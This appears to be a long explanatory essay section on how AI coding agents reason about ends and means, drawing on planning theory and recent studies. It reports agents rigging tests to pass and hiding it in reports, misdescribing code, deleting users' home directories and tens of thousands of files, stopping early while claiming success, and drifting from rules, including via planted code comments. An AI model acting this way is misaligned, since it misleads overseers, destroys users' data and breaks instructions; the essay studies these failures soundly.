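METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting it as success overstates that ability if the model cheated because it couldn't solve them. Discarding the attempts removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

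It can also be unclear what counts as cheating. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild existing programs, and in one condition gave them internet access but told them not to cheat. A majority of nine language-model judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20 to 36 percent of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. But the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of the tasks.

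### Agents that do not mention it

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research describes similar behavior in everyday use. He had been running agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for long periods without supervision on very difficult tasks. The agents often cheated, in well over half of runs on some kinds of task, and didn't make this clear in their reports.

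In one case, a user had several agents work separately on raising a score and asked another to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach got its high score by blatant cheating, but the merging agent didn't flag this, so he wasted time combining and tuning the results. When he asked about cheating, the agent immediately said that there had been some. Agents that had skipped parts of a job likewise tended to admit it as soon as he asked whether they had followed all the instructions.

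He suspects that training led the agents to seek *apparent success*. When a grader can't easily check the work, an agent scores higher by hiding a gap than by pointing it out. He attributes most of the behavior to habits that training rewarded, and doesn't think the agents have a coherent hidden goal.

This is one person's experience, and he warns that his tasks were unusually hard to do and to check. He also couldn't always tell misbehavior from lack of ability. He gave a 70 percent chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks. The clean record of the Claude 5.5 models in Ozer and Nti's experiment fits that forecast but is only weak evidence for it, because checking a 20-line function against its specification is easy.

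### Bad reasoning or a different end

An agent that writes code to fit a wrong test may be trying to do what the user wants but reasoning badly about what that is, and so concluding that the user wants the tests to pass. Or it may be reasoning well toward an end that training gave it, such as a passing result, regardless of what the user wants.

Training can produce this behavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that rewarded exploiting flaws in the grading. Its cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent. The same training also led copies of the model to cheat after they had learned a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. But on single-turn writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, those copies still cheated less than the original model. The coding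 environments therefore seem to have taught them something narrower than a general desire for high scores, perhaps only a habit.

An obvious test of the two explanations is to ask the agent whether the shortcut is legitimate. An agent that has misjudged what users want should defend it, whereas one with a different end might condemn it and take it anyway. Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 workplace dilemmas, including whether to mark a failing test as skipped so that the results look clean. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in these dilemmas, but it cheated in 86 percent of its coding attempts. This rules out the simplest kind of ignorance. However, each dilemma spelled out the shortcut, whereas in the coding tasks the agent had to recognize that its own plan was one. Similarly, Redwood's agents admitted cheating when asked, but the question may have drawn their attention to something they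 hadn't been considering.

The agents' reasoning during the task is better evidence. In 97 percent of the 467 cheating attempts, it recognized that the test contradicted the specification, so these agents weren't confused about the facts. In 34 percent, it described the agent's own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, wondered whether "the grader would catch it." Such cases are hard to explain as a sincere misreading of the user. (Both figures may be too low, because two models supplied only summaries of their reasoning.)

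In many other cases, the agent seems to have argued itself into a view of what the user wanted. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." This argument is poor but not absurd when the instructions say that the task will be accepted if all the tests pass. Zhong and colleagues found an agent justifying similar behavior as "backward compatibility", and couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

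A sincere misreading shouldn't depend on who is watching, so an agent's response to being watched may also help identify one. Telling agents that a human would review every file change reduced cheating from 97 to 75 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95 to 43 percent for Kimi K3, but had no clear effect on the other models that cheated. The notice might, however, have worked by reminding agents that a person cared about the code. Kimi K3 usually explained what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected, which suggests bad judgment about conflicting instructions more than an attempt to pass by any means. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict, and misrepresented its code as following the specification in about half of its attempts.

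Ozer and Nti then told the agents that the specification took priority, and cheating stopped in all 280 attempts. They infer that the models could handle the conflict honestly once they were told which instruction came first. This favors the view that the agents had misjudged the user's priorities. However, the new instructions also said that reporting a conflict was "an acceptable outcome," so an agent that cared only about having its work accepted would also have had no reason to cheat. Clear instructions don't always work, either. GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time on the self-contradictory tests even when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain the problem, compared with 66 percent under looser instructions.

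A better experiment would separate what the user wants from what gets the work accepted. The researchers could tell the agent that the user needs code that follows the specification, but that an automatic grader will accept or reject the work based only on the tests. An agent that had only misunderstood what the user wanted would then leave the wrong test failing, while an agent that treats passing the tests as its end would still make that test pass.

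## Choosing means that do not serve the end

An agent can aim at the right goal but choose steps that don't achieve it, or that achieve it by damaging something else. This differs from rigging a test, which does achieve what the agent is after. Planning researchers have studied this failure for decades and have defined exactly when a plan works, though a plan can meet that definition and still be bad.

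### What makes a plan valid

In a planning problem, such as Thomason's example of a trip to the airport, each action has *preconditions*, which must be true for it to work, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. A plan is *valid* if every precondition holds when its action runs and the goal holds after the last action.

Suppose the billing database stores invoice totals in dollars, in a column called `total`. A new version of the program needs them in cents, in a column called `total_cents`, with the old column gone. The maintenance agent plans four steps:

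| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the invoice table to a backup | The disk has room | A backup exists |
| 2. Add the column `total_cents` | No column has that name | The column exists and is empty |
| 3. Fill `total_cents` with 100 × `total` | Both columns exist | `total_cents` holds every total in cents |
| 4. Delete `total` | `total` exists | `total` and its contents are gone |

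In this order the plan is valid. If the agent leaves out step 2, step 3 stops with an error because there is no column to fill. Leaving out step 3 is worse. The database will delete a column whether or not its contents have been copied, so the plan finishes without an error and leaves an empty column, with the totals surviving only in the backup. If the agent swaps steps 3 and 4, it loses the same data but gets an error when it tries to read the deleted column.

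A step can also undo an earlier one. After step 3, a careful agent might test the backup by restoring it over the live table. The backup dates from before step 2, so the restore removes `total_cents`. Step 4 then deletes `total`, leaving the table with no totals.

Suppose the finance department has a stored report that reads the `total` column. Some databases will not delete a column that a report depends on unless the command includes an option to delete the report as well. An agent that adds this option produces the intended table but also deletes the finance report. The plan is still valid by the definition, because keeping the report was not part of the goal.

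The other plans are faulty inferences, provided the agent knew what each step does.

### When another end turns up

A valid deductive argument stays valid when a premise is added. Kenny pointed out that practical inference lacks this property. The four-step plan is good enough if the only end is to store totals in cents. It becomes unacceptable once the agent also has to keep the finance report working, even though every fact behind the plan is still true.

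Kenny explained the difference by the direction of the inference. Deduction goes from premises to a conclusion they guarantee, whereas practical reasoning goes from an end to a plan that would guarantee it. Each added end is therefore one more thing the plan must guarantee. Guaranteeing the end is, by itself, a very permissive standard. "Migrate the table, then erase the finance department's files" also guarantees that the totals will be in cents, and only some other end rules it out.

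Thomason doubts that Kenny's theory gives a satisfactory account of validity, and thinks that later work on planning in computer science largely solved the problem of formalizing means-end reasoning. That work still requires someone to state the goal. A maintainer who asks for a migration won't list everything else in the company that the migration should leave intact, so the agent has to supply most of those ends itself.

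### Conditions that nobody lists

Preconditions have a similar problem. Step 1 needs room on the disk, permission to write there, a disk that isn't failing, and a table that nobody replaces halfway through. No list of an action's preconditions is complete, which John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the *qualification problem*. Thomason mentions that researchers have used cracking an egg into a bowl as a benchmark for common-sense reasoning. The bowl must be the right way up, the egg must be raw, and there are always more conditions to add. In practice, a planner assumes that nothing unusual is in the way until it has evidence otherwise.

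The assumption that clearing a folder affects only that folder failed for a developer who gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eleven repair jobs on a set of programs for analyzing options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, which relays his account from Reddit, ten jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, or folder links, to his live files. The agent's cleanup followed them and deleted about 55,500 files in under two minutes, when it should have deleted about 7,300. The assumption holds if the folder contains no links, but few people would think to state that condition until they had lost something.

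The *frame problem* is that a planner has to work out what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Filling `total_cents` doesn't alter customers' addresses, but a purely logical description doesn't imply this unless it includes a statement about addresses. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could mean 100,000 statements, almost all of them saying that an action leaves a fact unchanged. Planning systems therefore usually assume that each fact stays the same unless an action's listed effects change it, which Thomason calls "causal inertia." He reports that no single theory has prevailed, though the surviving ones give the right results in a wide range of test cases.

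A language-model agent seldom writes out such a description, so it has to notice for itself which earlier facts a new step has changed. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, had asked Claude for a script that would give each of his agents its own temporary folder and delete the folder afterward. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Claude tested whether the script would recognize dangerous targets, including his home directory, and the script did. Claude then cleaned up with a command that reused the variable from the test. The variable evidently still named the home directory, so the command deleted that directory. Testing a dangerous path and cleaning up afterward are both sensible, but the test had changed what the variable referred to. Guillemot recovered most of his data from other records.

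### The deleted home directories

Similar reports concerned Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when the agent had full access to the computer and was running without automatic review or a sandbox, which limits what an agent can touch. On Mac and Linux computers, the variable `$HOME` stores the location of the home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. The model tried to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory, then mistakenly deleted the home directory instead.

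If the agent meant to delete the temporary directory when it had finished, the name it used had to refer to that directory at the time of deletion. Sottiaux's statement does not explain why the agent deleted the wrong one. The override may have failed, or it may have worked for one command and not carried over to the next, as happens when an agent runs each command in a fresh session. Or the agent may have confused two folders. The agent acted on a false belief if it thought the override was still in force, but made some other error if it knew the override had lapsed and deleted `$HOME` anyway.

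The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* gives slightly more detail about one case. The investor Matt Shumer reported that a sub-agent reviewing a cleanup task "misexpanded" `$HOME`, substituting the wrong value, and then ran a deletion command on his home directory. This is one user's report and doesn't establish what happened in the other cases.

Sottiaux calls the deletions an "honest mistake." The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that OpenAI had documented the model's tendency to look for alternatives and take destructive actions when it should have asked the user, and that instructions to be especially persistent made this worse. Neither source shows whether that tendency contributed to these deletions.

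The method is dangerous regardless of the cause. Overriding `$HOME` can be useful because it makes programs store their settings in the temporary folder. But if an agent later deletes `$HOME` when the override is not in effect, it will delete the user's files. Using the temporary folder's full path would avoid this risk, but it wouldn't prevent every such accident. Willison (2025) quotes a Claude Code command that named three project folders for deletion and then `~/`, shorthand for the home directory.

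### Intending the means

An agent can also know what its end requires and not intend to do it. Suppose the maintenance agent intends to finish the migration tonight, believes it has to make a backup first, and doesn't intend to make one. It violates a requirement philosophers call *means-end coherence*: an agent that intends an end and believes some means is necessary to it must intend the means.

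The agent could satisfy this requirement by deciding to make the backup. Philosophers dispute whether it could equally well give up the migration. John Broome thinks it could, because the requirement prohibits a combination of attitudes and leaves open which one to change. On the rival, narrow reading, anyone who has the end and the belief must intend the means. Bad ends are a problem for this reading, because an agent that intends to hide an overcharge, and believes it has to falsify a log to do so, would be rationally required to intend the falsification.

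Niko Kolodny objects that Broome's version treats too many ways of resolving the conflict as equal. The agent would also become coherent if it stopped believing that it needed a backup just because it did not intend to make one. Nobody can reason from that intention to that belief, since not intending to make a backup is no evidence that one is unnecessary. Broome's defenders can answer that separate requirements on belief forbid this change. Their answer seems adequate for judging an agent's state of mind at a given moment, but Kolodny is asking how an agent should resolve the conflict, and the list of permitted combinations is not much help with that.

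An agent working for someone else has less freedom than the reasoner either philosopher describes. If the disk has no room for a backup, the agent may stop, but it should tell the maintainer that it has stopped and why. To do this, it needs to recognize that no acceptable plan is available, an ability researchers have tested.

### How well language models plan

In 2022 and 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave language models simple planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. The best models of the time solved few of them without help, and even fewer when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. Those models answered without the long reasoning used today, and the results no longer describe the field.

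Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested twelve models on 4,209 cases from 22 areas of use. In some, the model had to write a complete plan, with every tool call, before acting. In others it saw part of a run, including the results so far, and had to choose the next one to three actions. GPT-5 had the best score on complete plans, at 74.5 percent correct, and Gemini 3 Pro the best on next actions, at 80.1 percent. The weakest model scored 8.4 and 38.8 percent. A language model graded the plans, and one plan could contain several kinds of error:

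| Error | Complete plans with this error | Next-action answers with this error |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the goal | 0.3–7.8% | 3.0–9.0% |
| Stopping early or leaving out part of the task | 2.9–47.9% | 0.8–4.4% |
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 16.4–50.0% | 3.9–20.3% |
| Faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite or a wrong order | 6.3–45.1% | 12.7–44.3% |
| Misunderstanding a tool | 2.3–25.6% | 7.0–27.0% |
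| Inventing facts or results | 2.7–32.8% | 0.0–2.6% |

The ranges run from the best model to the worst. In complete plans, all twelve models broke constraints more often than they made logical errors. So a coherent plan that violates an instruction seems to be at least as much of a problem as one with its steps in the wrong order. When the models chose only the next actions, logical errors were the most common kind for all of them.

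Agents rarely misunderstood the goal, perhaps because the benchmark states its tasks more fully than a typical bug report does. In Zhou and colleagues' repository tasks, which left much unstated, agents failed more often at understanding the requirements than at planning.

When Sun and colleagues added tools that resembled the useful ones but did not help, GPT-5's score on complete plans fell from 77.3 to 55.4 percent, while its score on next actions fell from 85.3 to 78.7 percent. A wrong choice early in a complete plan can ruin everything after it, whereas a model choosing one action at a time starts from what has actually happened. In another experiment, they added alternative tools with different costs to 106 tasks that five strong models had all solved. The models then got between 82.5 and 91.2 percent right. Some of that drop may be chance variation between attempts, but it fits Thomason's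 view that choosing among several possible means is the characteristic difficulty of means-end reasoning.

The models were also poor at recognizing that a task was impossible. GPT-5 correctly declined 80 percent of tasks with contradictory constraints but only 40 percent of those with missing information. With a necessary tool removed, GPT-5 declined 75 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16 percent. An agent that fails to recognize impossible tasks would probably still produce a plan when it had no room for its backup.

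These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. The scores don't support the old claim that language models cannot plan, though the best model still got about a quarter of complete plans wrong.

### Plans in real repairs

Software repair also involves planning, and tests show whether the result works. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents that attempted the same 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from Python projects. One bug in Django, a framework for building websites, made a formatting function lose digits from precise decimal numbers. The correct fix is one line. Two of the agents used the same harness, SWE-agent, with different models. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and succeeded,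 in 37 actions. The agent using GPT-4 failed after 36 actions. It found the right file but edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

The GPT-4 agent evidently had a worse procedure, but it also struggled to write a working line of code, which no plan would have fixed. Across the study, agents that made their first edit later solved more bugs (ρ = 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match between two rankings), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (ρ = −0.78). But stronger models may both read first and write better code, so these correlations don't show how much the reading helps. One agent solved about 78 percent of the bugs while spending only 0.1 percent of its steps on checking.

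The agents hardly adapted their procedure to the task. Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately whether the repair was small or large. Giving an agent a procedure to follow might therefore help, and the study allows a rough test of this. OpenHands, another harness, has 5,602 characters of instructions that prescribe an eight-phase workflow, while SWE-agent has only 350 characters of instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53.0 percent of the bugs with OpenHands and 33.6 percent with SWE-agent. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 70.4 percent and 66.6 percent, respectively. The prescribed workflow may have made up for weak planning in the older model, although the harnesses also differ in their tools.

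There were 55 bugs that no agent solved, and twelve of these needed only a small change to one file. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best agents' patches with the official fixes. The agents had found the right file in all twelve cases but chose the wrong place or scope for the repair in ten. In matplotlib, a program for drawing charts, a figure's resolution doubled each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain high-resolution screens. The official fix is three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent understood the doubling and tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display. Its patch addressed the symptom but would not pass the tests, which examined the saved figure.

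Some of these failures may not be the agents' fault. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 benchmark problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. In one of the twelve agent failures, the agent followed the fix proposed in the bug report, but the official solution was a redesign. Carrying out a maintainer's suggestion is not obviously bad reasoning about means.

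### Checking a plan with another program

Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. A checking program starts from the initial state and goes through the steps in order. At each step, it rejects the plan if any precondition is false and otherwise applies the step's effects. After the last step, it checks whether the result meets the goal. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed pairing such a checker with a language model, which would write a plan, receive the errors and try again. For the database migration, the checker would catch the missing steps, the swapped steps and the backup restored at the wrong time.

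The checker would catch the loss of the finance report only if its description of step 4 included the effect on reports and its goal included keeping them. It relies on a correct model of the actions. If it modeled an override of `$HOME` as lasting for the whole run, it would approve a plan to delete `$HOME` at the end, even on a computer where the override had lapsed. Engineers can accurately describe a few database operations, but not every command that a coding agent might type. If a language model writes the descriptions, its errors carry over into the checker.

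The agent could instead rehearse the plan on a copy of the database, where the real software would produce the effects. This would reveal a broken report if the copy included it. The copy must also be separate from the original. The developer lost his options data through a folder that was itself a test environment, but whose junctions led to the live files.

A language model can review plans without a formal description of the actions, but less reliably. Sun and colleagues asked six open-weight models to revise their own complete plans. With no further guidance, their scores changed by anywhere from a loss of 4.7 percentage points to a gain of 6.7. When the researchers supplied a list of error types, scores rose by 12.7 to 29.3 points. The graders used the same list, so some of the improvement may come from writing plans to fit the grading criteria. In a fairer test, three models carried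 out their plans in two simulated environments. Revising a plan after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro raised similarity to a reference run by 3.4 to 5.5 points in one environment and the average reward by 0.03 to 0.07 in the other. These gains were far smaller than the rise in the plans' grades. For GPT-4o in the second environment, the share of correct plans rose from 35 to 65.5 percent, while the reward rose from 0.56 to 0.63.

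Some checks need hardly any model of the actions; a program can refuse every command that would delete a home directory without knowing what the agent is trying to do. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a brief secondhand summary, lists OpenAI's remedies, including stronger automated checks on risky deletions, further training, and instructions not to reuse system variables. Such a check has to cover every way the agent can access the file system. Guillemot's script correctly identified his home directory as dangerous to delete, but the cleanup command that deleted it evidently didn't go through the script.

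## Persisting too long and giving up too soon

A sound plan can stop making sense while an agent is carrying it out. Suppose the maintenance agent has started a six-hour job that recalculates a year of invoices under the old rounding rule. It might never finish if it reconsidered the whole plan after every invoice, but if it never reconsidered, it would carry on after the maintainer announced the new tax rule and produce a year of wrong totals. In Bratman's theory, an intention limits later reasoning, so the agent needs some way to tell when to reconsider the intention itself.

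### When to drop a goal

The best-known answer comes from Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). It defines a *persistent goal* as something that the agent wants to become true, believes is not yet true, and will not give up until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will. A commitment can also rest on a reason, in which case the agent may drop the goal when it believes the reason is gone. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) calls an agent without this extra condition "fanatically committed." Such an agent would go on repairing the billing program after the company had stopped using it.

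All of these conditions depend on what the agent believes, so it can follow them perfectly and still stop at the wrong time. The maintenance agent might believe it has repaired the build because the test passes on its own machine, which still has the old library. It might believe the repair is impossible because a server that stores older versions of the library doesn't respond, when the server is only restarting. Or it might read that the company will replace the billing program on Friday, conclude that nobody needs the repair, and miss a later message postponing the replacement. An agent can also make the opposite mistake of believing that a finished job is unfinished, and may then charge a customer twice.

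The two basic conditions also ignore the resources each attempt uses. Proving that a software repair is impossible is hard, so an agent that stopped only at success or proven impossibility could go on forever. Suppose the agent thinks its approach has a 50 percent chance of being workable, and that each attempt at a workable approach has a 30 percent chance of success. Its first attempt then has a 15 percent chance of success. After five failures, the probability that the approach is workable has fallen to about 14 percent, and the next attempt has only a 4 percent chance of success. If the repair is worth 20 times the resources an attempt uses, the agent should continue only while the chance of success is above 5 percent, so it should now try something else. An agent that attributes every failure to bad luck will keep estimating 15 percent and never stop.

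### Bold and cautious agents

An agent also has to decide how often to reconsider its plan. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this with a simplified version of the Tileworld, which simulates a robot in an environment that changes while the robot is thinking. *Introducing the Tileworld* explains that researchers can adjust both the robot and the environment to see which way of managing the robot's reasoning suits which conditions. In the simplified version, the robot moves around a grid and scores points by reaching holes, which appear and vanish unpredictably. *Bold* robots finished their current plan before reconsidering it, while *cautious* ones reconsidered at every opportunity.

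Bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious robots could do better, because they detected that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. Longer planning times shifted the advantage toward bold robots.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose every target is ten steps away, a step takes one unit of time, and a target may vanish at any moment. The bold agent plans once and discovers only on arrival whether the target is still there. The cautious agent plans again before every step. A third agent plans once but notices, at no cost, if its target has gone, and then picks another. The last three columns give the number of targets each agent reaches in 100 units of time:

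| Chance per unit of time that a target vanishes | Time needed to plan | Bold | Cautious | Bold, but notices a vanished target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

The cautious agent beats the bold one only when the world changes quickly and planning takes little time. The agent that notices vanished targets beats both every time, because it gets most of the benefit of reconsidering without the delay. The calculation somewhat overstates this advantage, because it assumes that checks are instant and always correct, and that no closer target ever appears. Still, the maintenance agent could do something similar by checking for new messages from the maintainer before each batch of invoices and reconsidering its plan only if it finds one.

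### Loops and early stopping

A language-model agent usually has no fixed policy on when to reconsider, and could change course on any turn. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three failures: stopping before the task is complete, continuing after it is complete, and repeating earlier steps without a good reason.

Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, measured how often coding agents get stuck. They ran three fairly small open-weight models in each of six harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 1,800 runs, 1,100 failed. In the largest group of failures (35.1 percent), the agent stalled, repeated useless actions or ran out of budget before finishing a repair. Another 32.9 percent ended in wrong or incomplete fixes. In the rest, the agent did not properly check its repair (12.8 percent), it edited none of the right files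 (11.7 percent), or its tools or its exchange with the harness broke down (7.5 percent).

The 35.1 percent is an upper limit on how often these agents persisted unreasonably, because it includes agents that were making progress when the budget ran out. The labels are also fairly uncertain. Two language models labeled the runs independently and agreed on 784 of the 1,100 (κ = 0.600), and a language model resolved the disagreements.

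The proportion of failures due to loops or exhausted budgets depended heavily on the harness. For Qwen3-Coder-Next it ranged from 3 to 95 percent. The 95 percent was with SWE-agent, where the model typically made 169 calls per task and solved 22 of the 100 tasks. With OpenHands it typically made 119 calls and solved 63, and loops or exhausted budgets accounted for 32 percent of its failures. The model mattered too, since the figure for Devstral-Small with SWE-agent was only 25 percent. Some of the variation may come from the harnesses' different limits on steps and time, but a model's tendency to loop evidently isn't fixed.

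Persistence can also help an agent if each new attempt differs from the last. Qwen3-Coder-Next got stuck more than the other two models, but it also solved the most tasks. Its training emphasized long tasks and recovery from errors, which may have taught it to keep trying.

Many of the other failures look like stopping too soon. In 632 of the 1,100 (57 percent), the run ended with a completed repair that was wrong, in the wrong place or poorly checked, often with budget left. The agent didn't choose to stop every time, because one of the harnesses follows a fixed sequence of steps and determines when the run ends. An agent that has run every test it can find and seen them all pass also has no obvious reason to continue.

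Clearer evidence of early stopping comes from a benchmark in which agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that agents declared the task done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs. In 393 of those (37 percent), the grid still held a wrong entry. The agent had received a confirmation for that entry, but the confirmation meant only that the system had stored it. An agent that takes "saved" to mean "correct" will stop pursuing its goal too early and will probably tell the user that it has succeeded.

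Early stopping is harder to detect than looping. A harness can count repeated commands and interrupt the agent, but an agent that stops early produces much the same final message as one that has finished the task.

### Goal drift

An agent can also keep working but gradually depart from the goal it was given. Researchers call this *goal drift*. A coding agent with permission to change only certain files might respect the limit for fifty turns and then start editing others.

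*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, AIES 2025) describes an experiment in which four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each managed a simulated stock portfolio. The researchers told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The profitable companies had high emissions, so an agent could not do both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news and emails that favored the other goal but never told them to switch.

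The researchers scored drift by taking the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal without the pressure and subtracting the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 percent scored 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. But drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal. So some of the drift may have been a reasonable response to unclear instructions, since a human fund manager who received a stream of complaints from clients might also wonder whether the goal still stood.

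A harder version is less open to this objection. The agents had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, even when it had pursued profits for 64 quarters. Its one notable lapse came in the longest runs with added pressure, when it failed to sell the high-emission stocks it already held. The other models were also worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones.

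Drift increased with the time spent on the temporary goal. Arike and colleagues suspect that the models copy the pattern of behavior in their own context. When the researchers erased the agent's history before the switch but left its portfolio intact, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit-seeking phase. Replacing that phase with filler text of the same length mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. The evidence for copying is only suggestive, since many of the differences were not statistically significant.

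*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original pressure and with emphatic instructions, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. This fits the idea that agents copy patterns from their context, and it matters in practice because agents increasingly take over unfinished work from other agents.

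Most of the models that failed to recover recognized the correct goal. In the longest takeover test, for example, they invested new money correctly but did not sell the holdings they had inherited. The researchers count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, but it might equally be poor execution of the right goal.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt halfway through a run, replacing profits with emissions as the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits. Either they did not detect the change or they gave more weight to what they had been doing. Under Cohen and Levesque's conditions, they should have stopped because their reason for pursuing profits was gone. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually switched.

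Coding agents can drift from their instructions in response to comments in the code they are working on. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve programming tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout. In a payment service, the rule was to save time by using stored login information without checking it again. The code's comments included arguments that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

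GPT-5 mini hardly drifted when the researchers reversed the setup, with the rule requiring the security check and the comments arguing for speed. It apparently gave up the original rule partly because that rule conflicted with a preference for security it had acquired in training. Many maintainers would share that preference but would want the agent to raise the problem with them instead of quietly breaking the rule. The researchers also point out that an attacker who can add comments to the code could invent a security problem to make an agent disobey its instructions.

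Drift is hard to catch while it is happening. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this is because it grows gradually out of actions that each look plausible. Planning ahead doesn't reliably prevent it, and a check at the end may find the problem only after hours of wasted work. The paper therefore proposes training a second agent to watch the first and intervene during the run.

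### Recovering from a mistake

If agents copy the behavior in their own history, removing mistakes from it might help, but this also removes evidence about the state of the world, including any effects the mistakes still have. Many harnesses already shorten the history to save space, and some repair it after a failed step.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when the record and the world disagree. They took 319 runs of the grid task in which an agent had entered a wrong value, and froze each one at that point. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there with different versions of the history. The grid held the same wrong value every time. Recovery was measured as the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, that held the right value at the end:

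| History that the new agent received | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The original, including the mistake | 50% |
| The original, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original, plus a note identifying the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |
| An altered version in which the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The altered history contained the right value, yet the agents did worse with it than with the original. One explanation is that agents use their history as a list of what remains to be done, and don't go back to a square that appears finished. This would be the false belief in success that Cohen and Levesque's conditions can't guard against. This explanation can't be complete, because most of the loss was on other squares.

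Most of the gain from the truthful note was on the square it named, and a note giving only the right value produced most of that gain. A note that pointed out the mistake without giving the right value had no clear effect. In real work, there may be nobody who knows the right value when the agent discovers its error.

A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, for instance by sending an email. They then varied both whether the change had really happened and whether the history recorded it as a success or a failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the following shares of tasks:

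| | The change had happened | The change had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| History recorded a success | 49% | 28% |
| History recorded a failure | 38% | 45% |

A false record of success was harmful, although agents made the request again anyway in about half of those runs. A false record of failure led to unnecessary repetition. In tasks where the change added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row a second time in 51 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent when the history correctly recorded a success. The false error message indicated that no data had changed, and the agent would have had to look at the database to find out otherwise, so the repetition was not careless.

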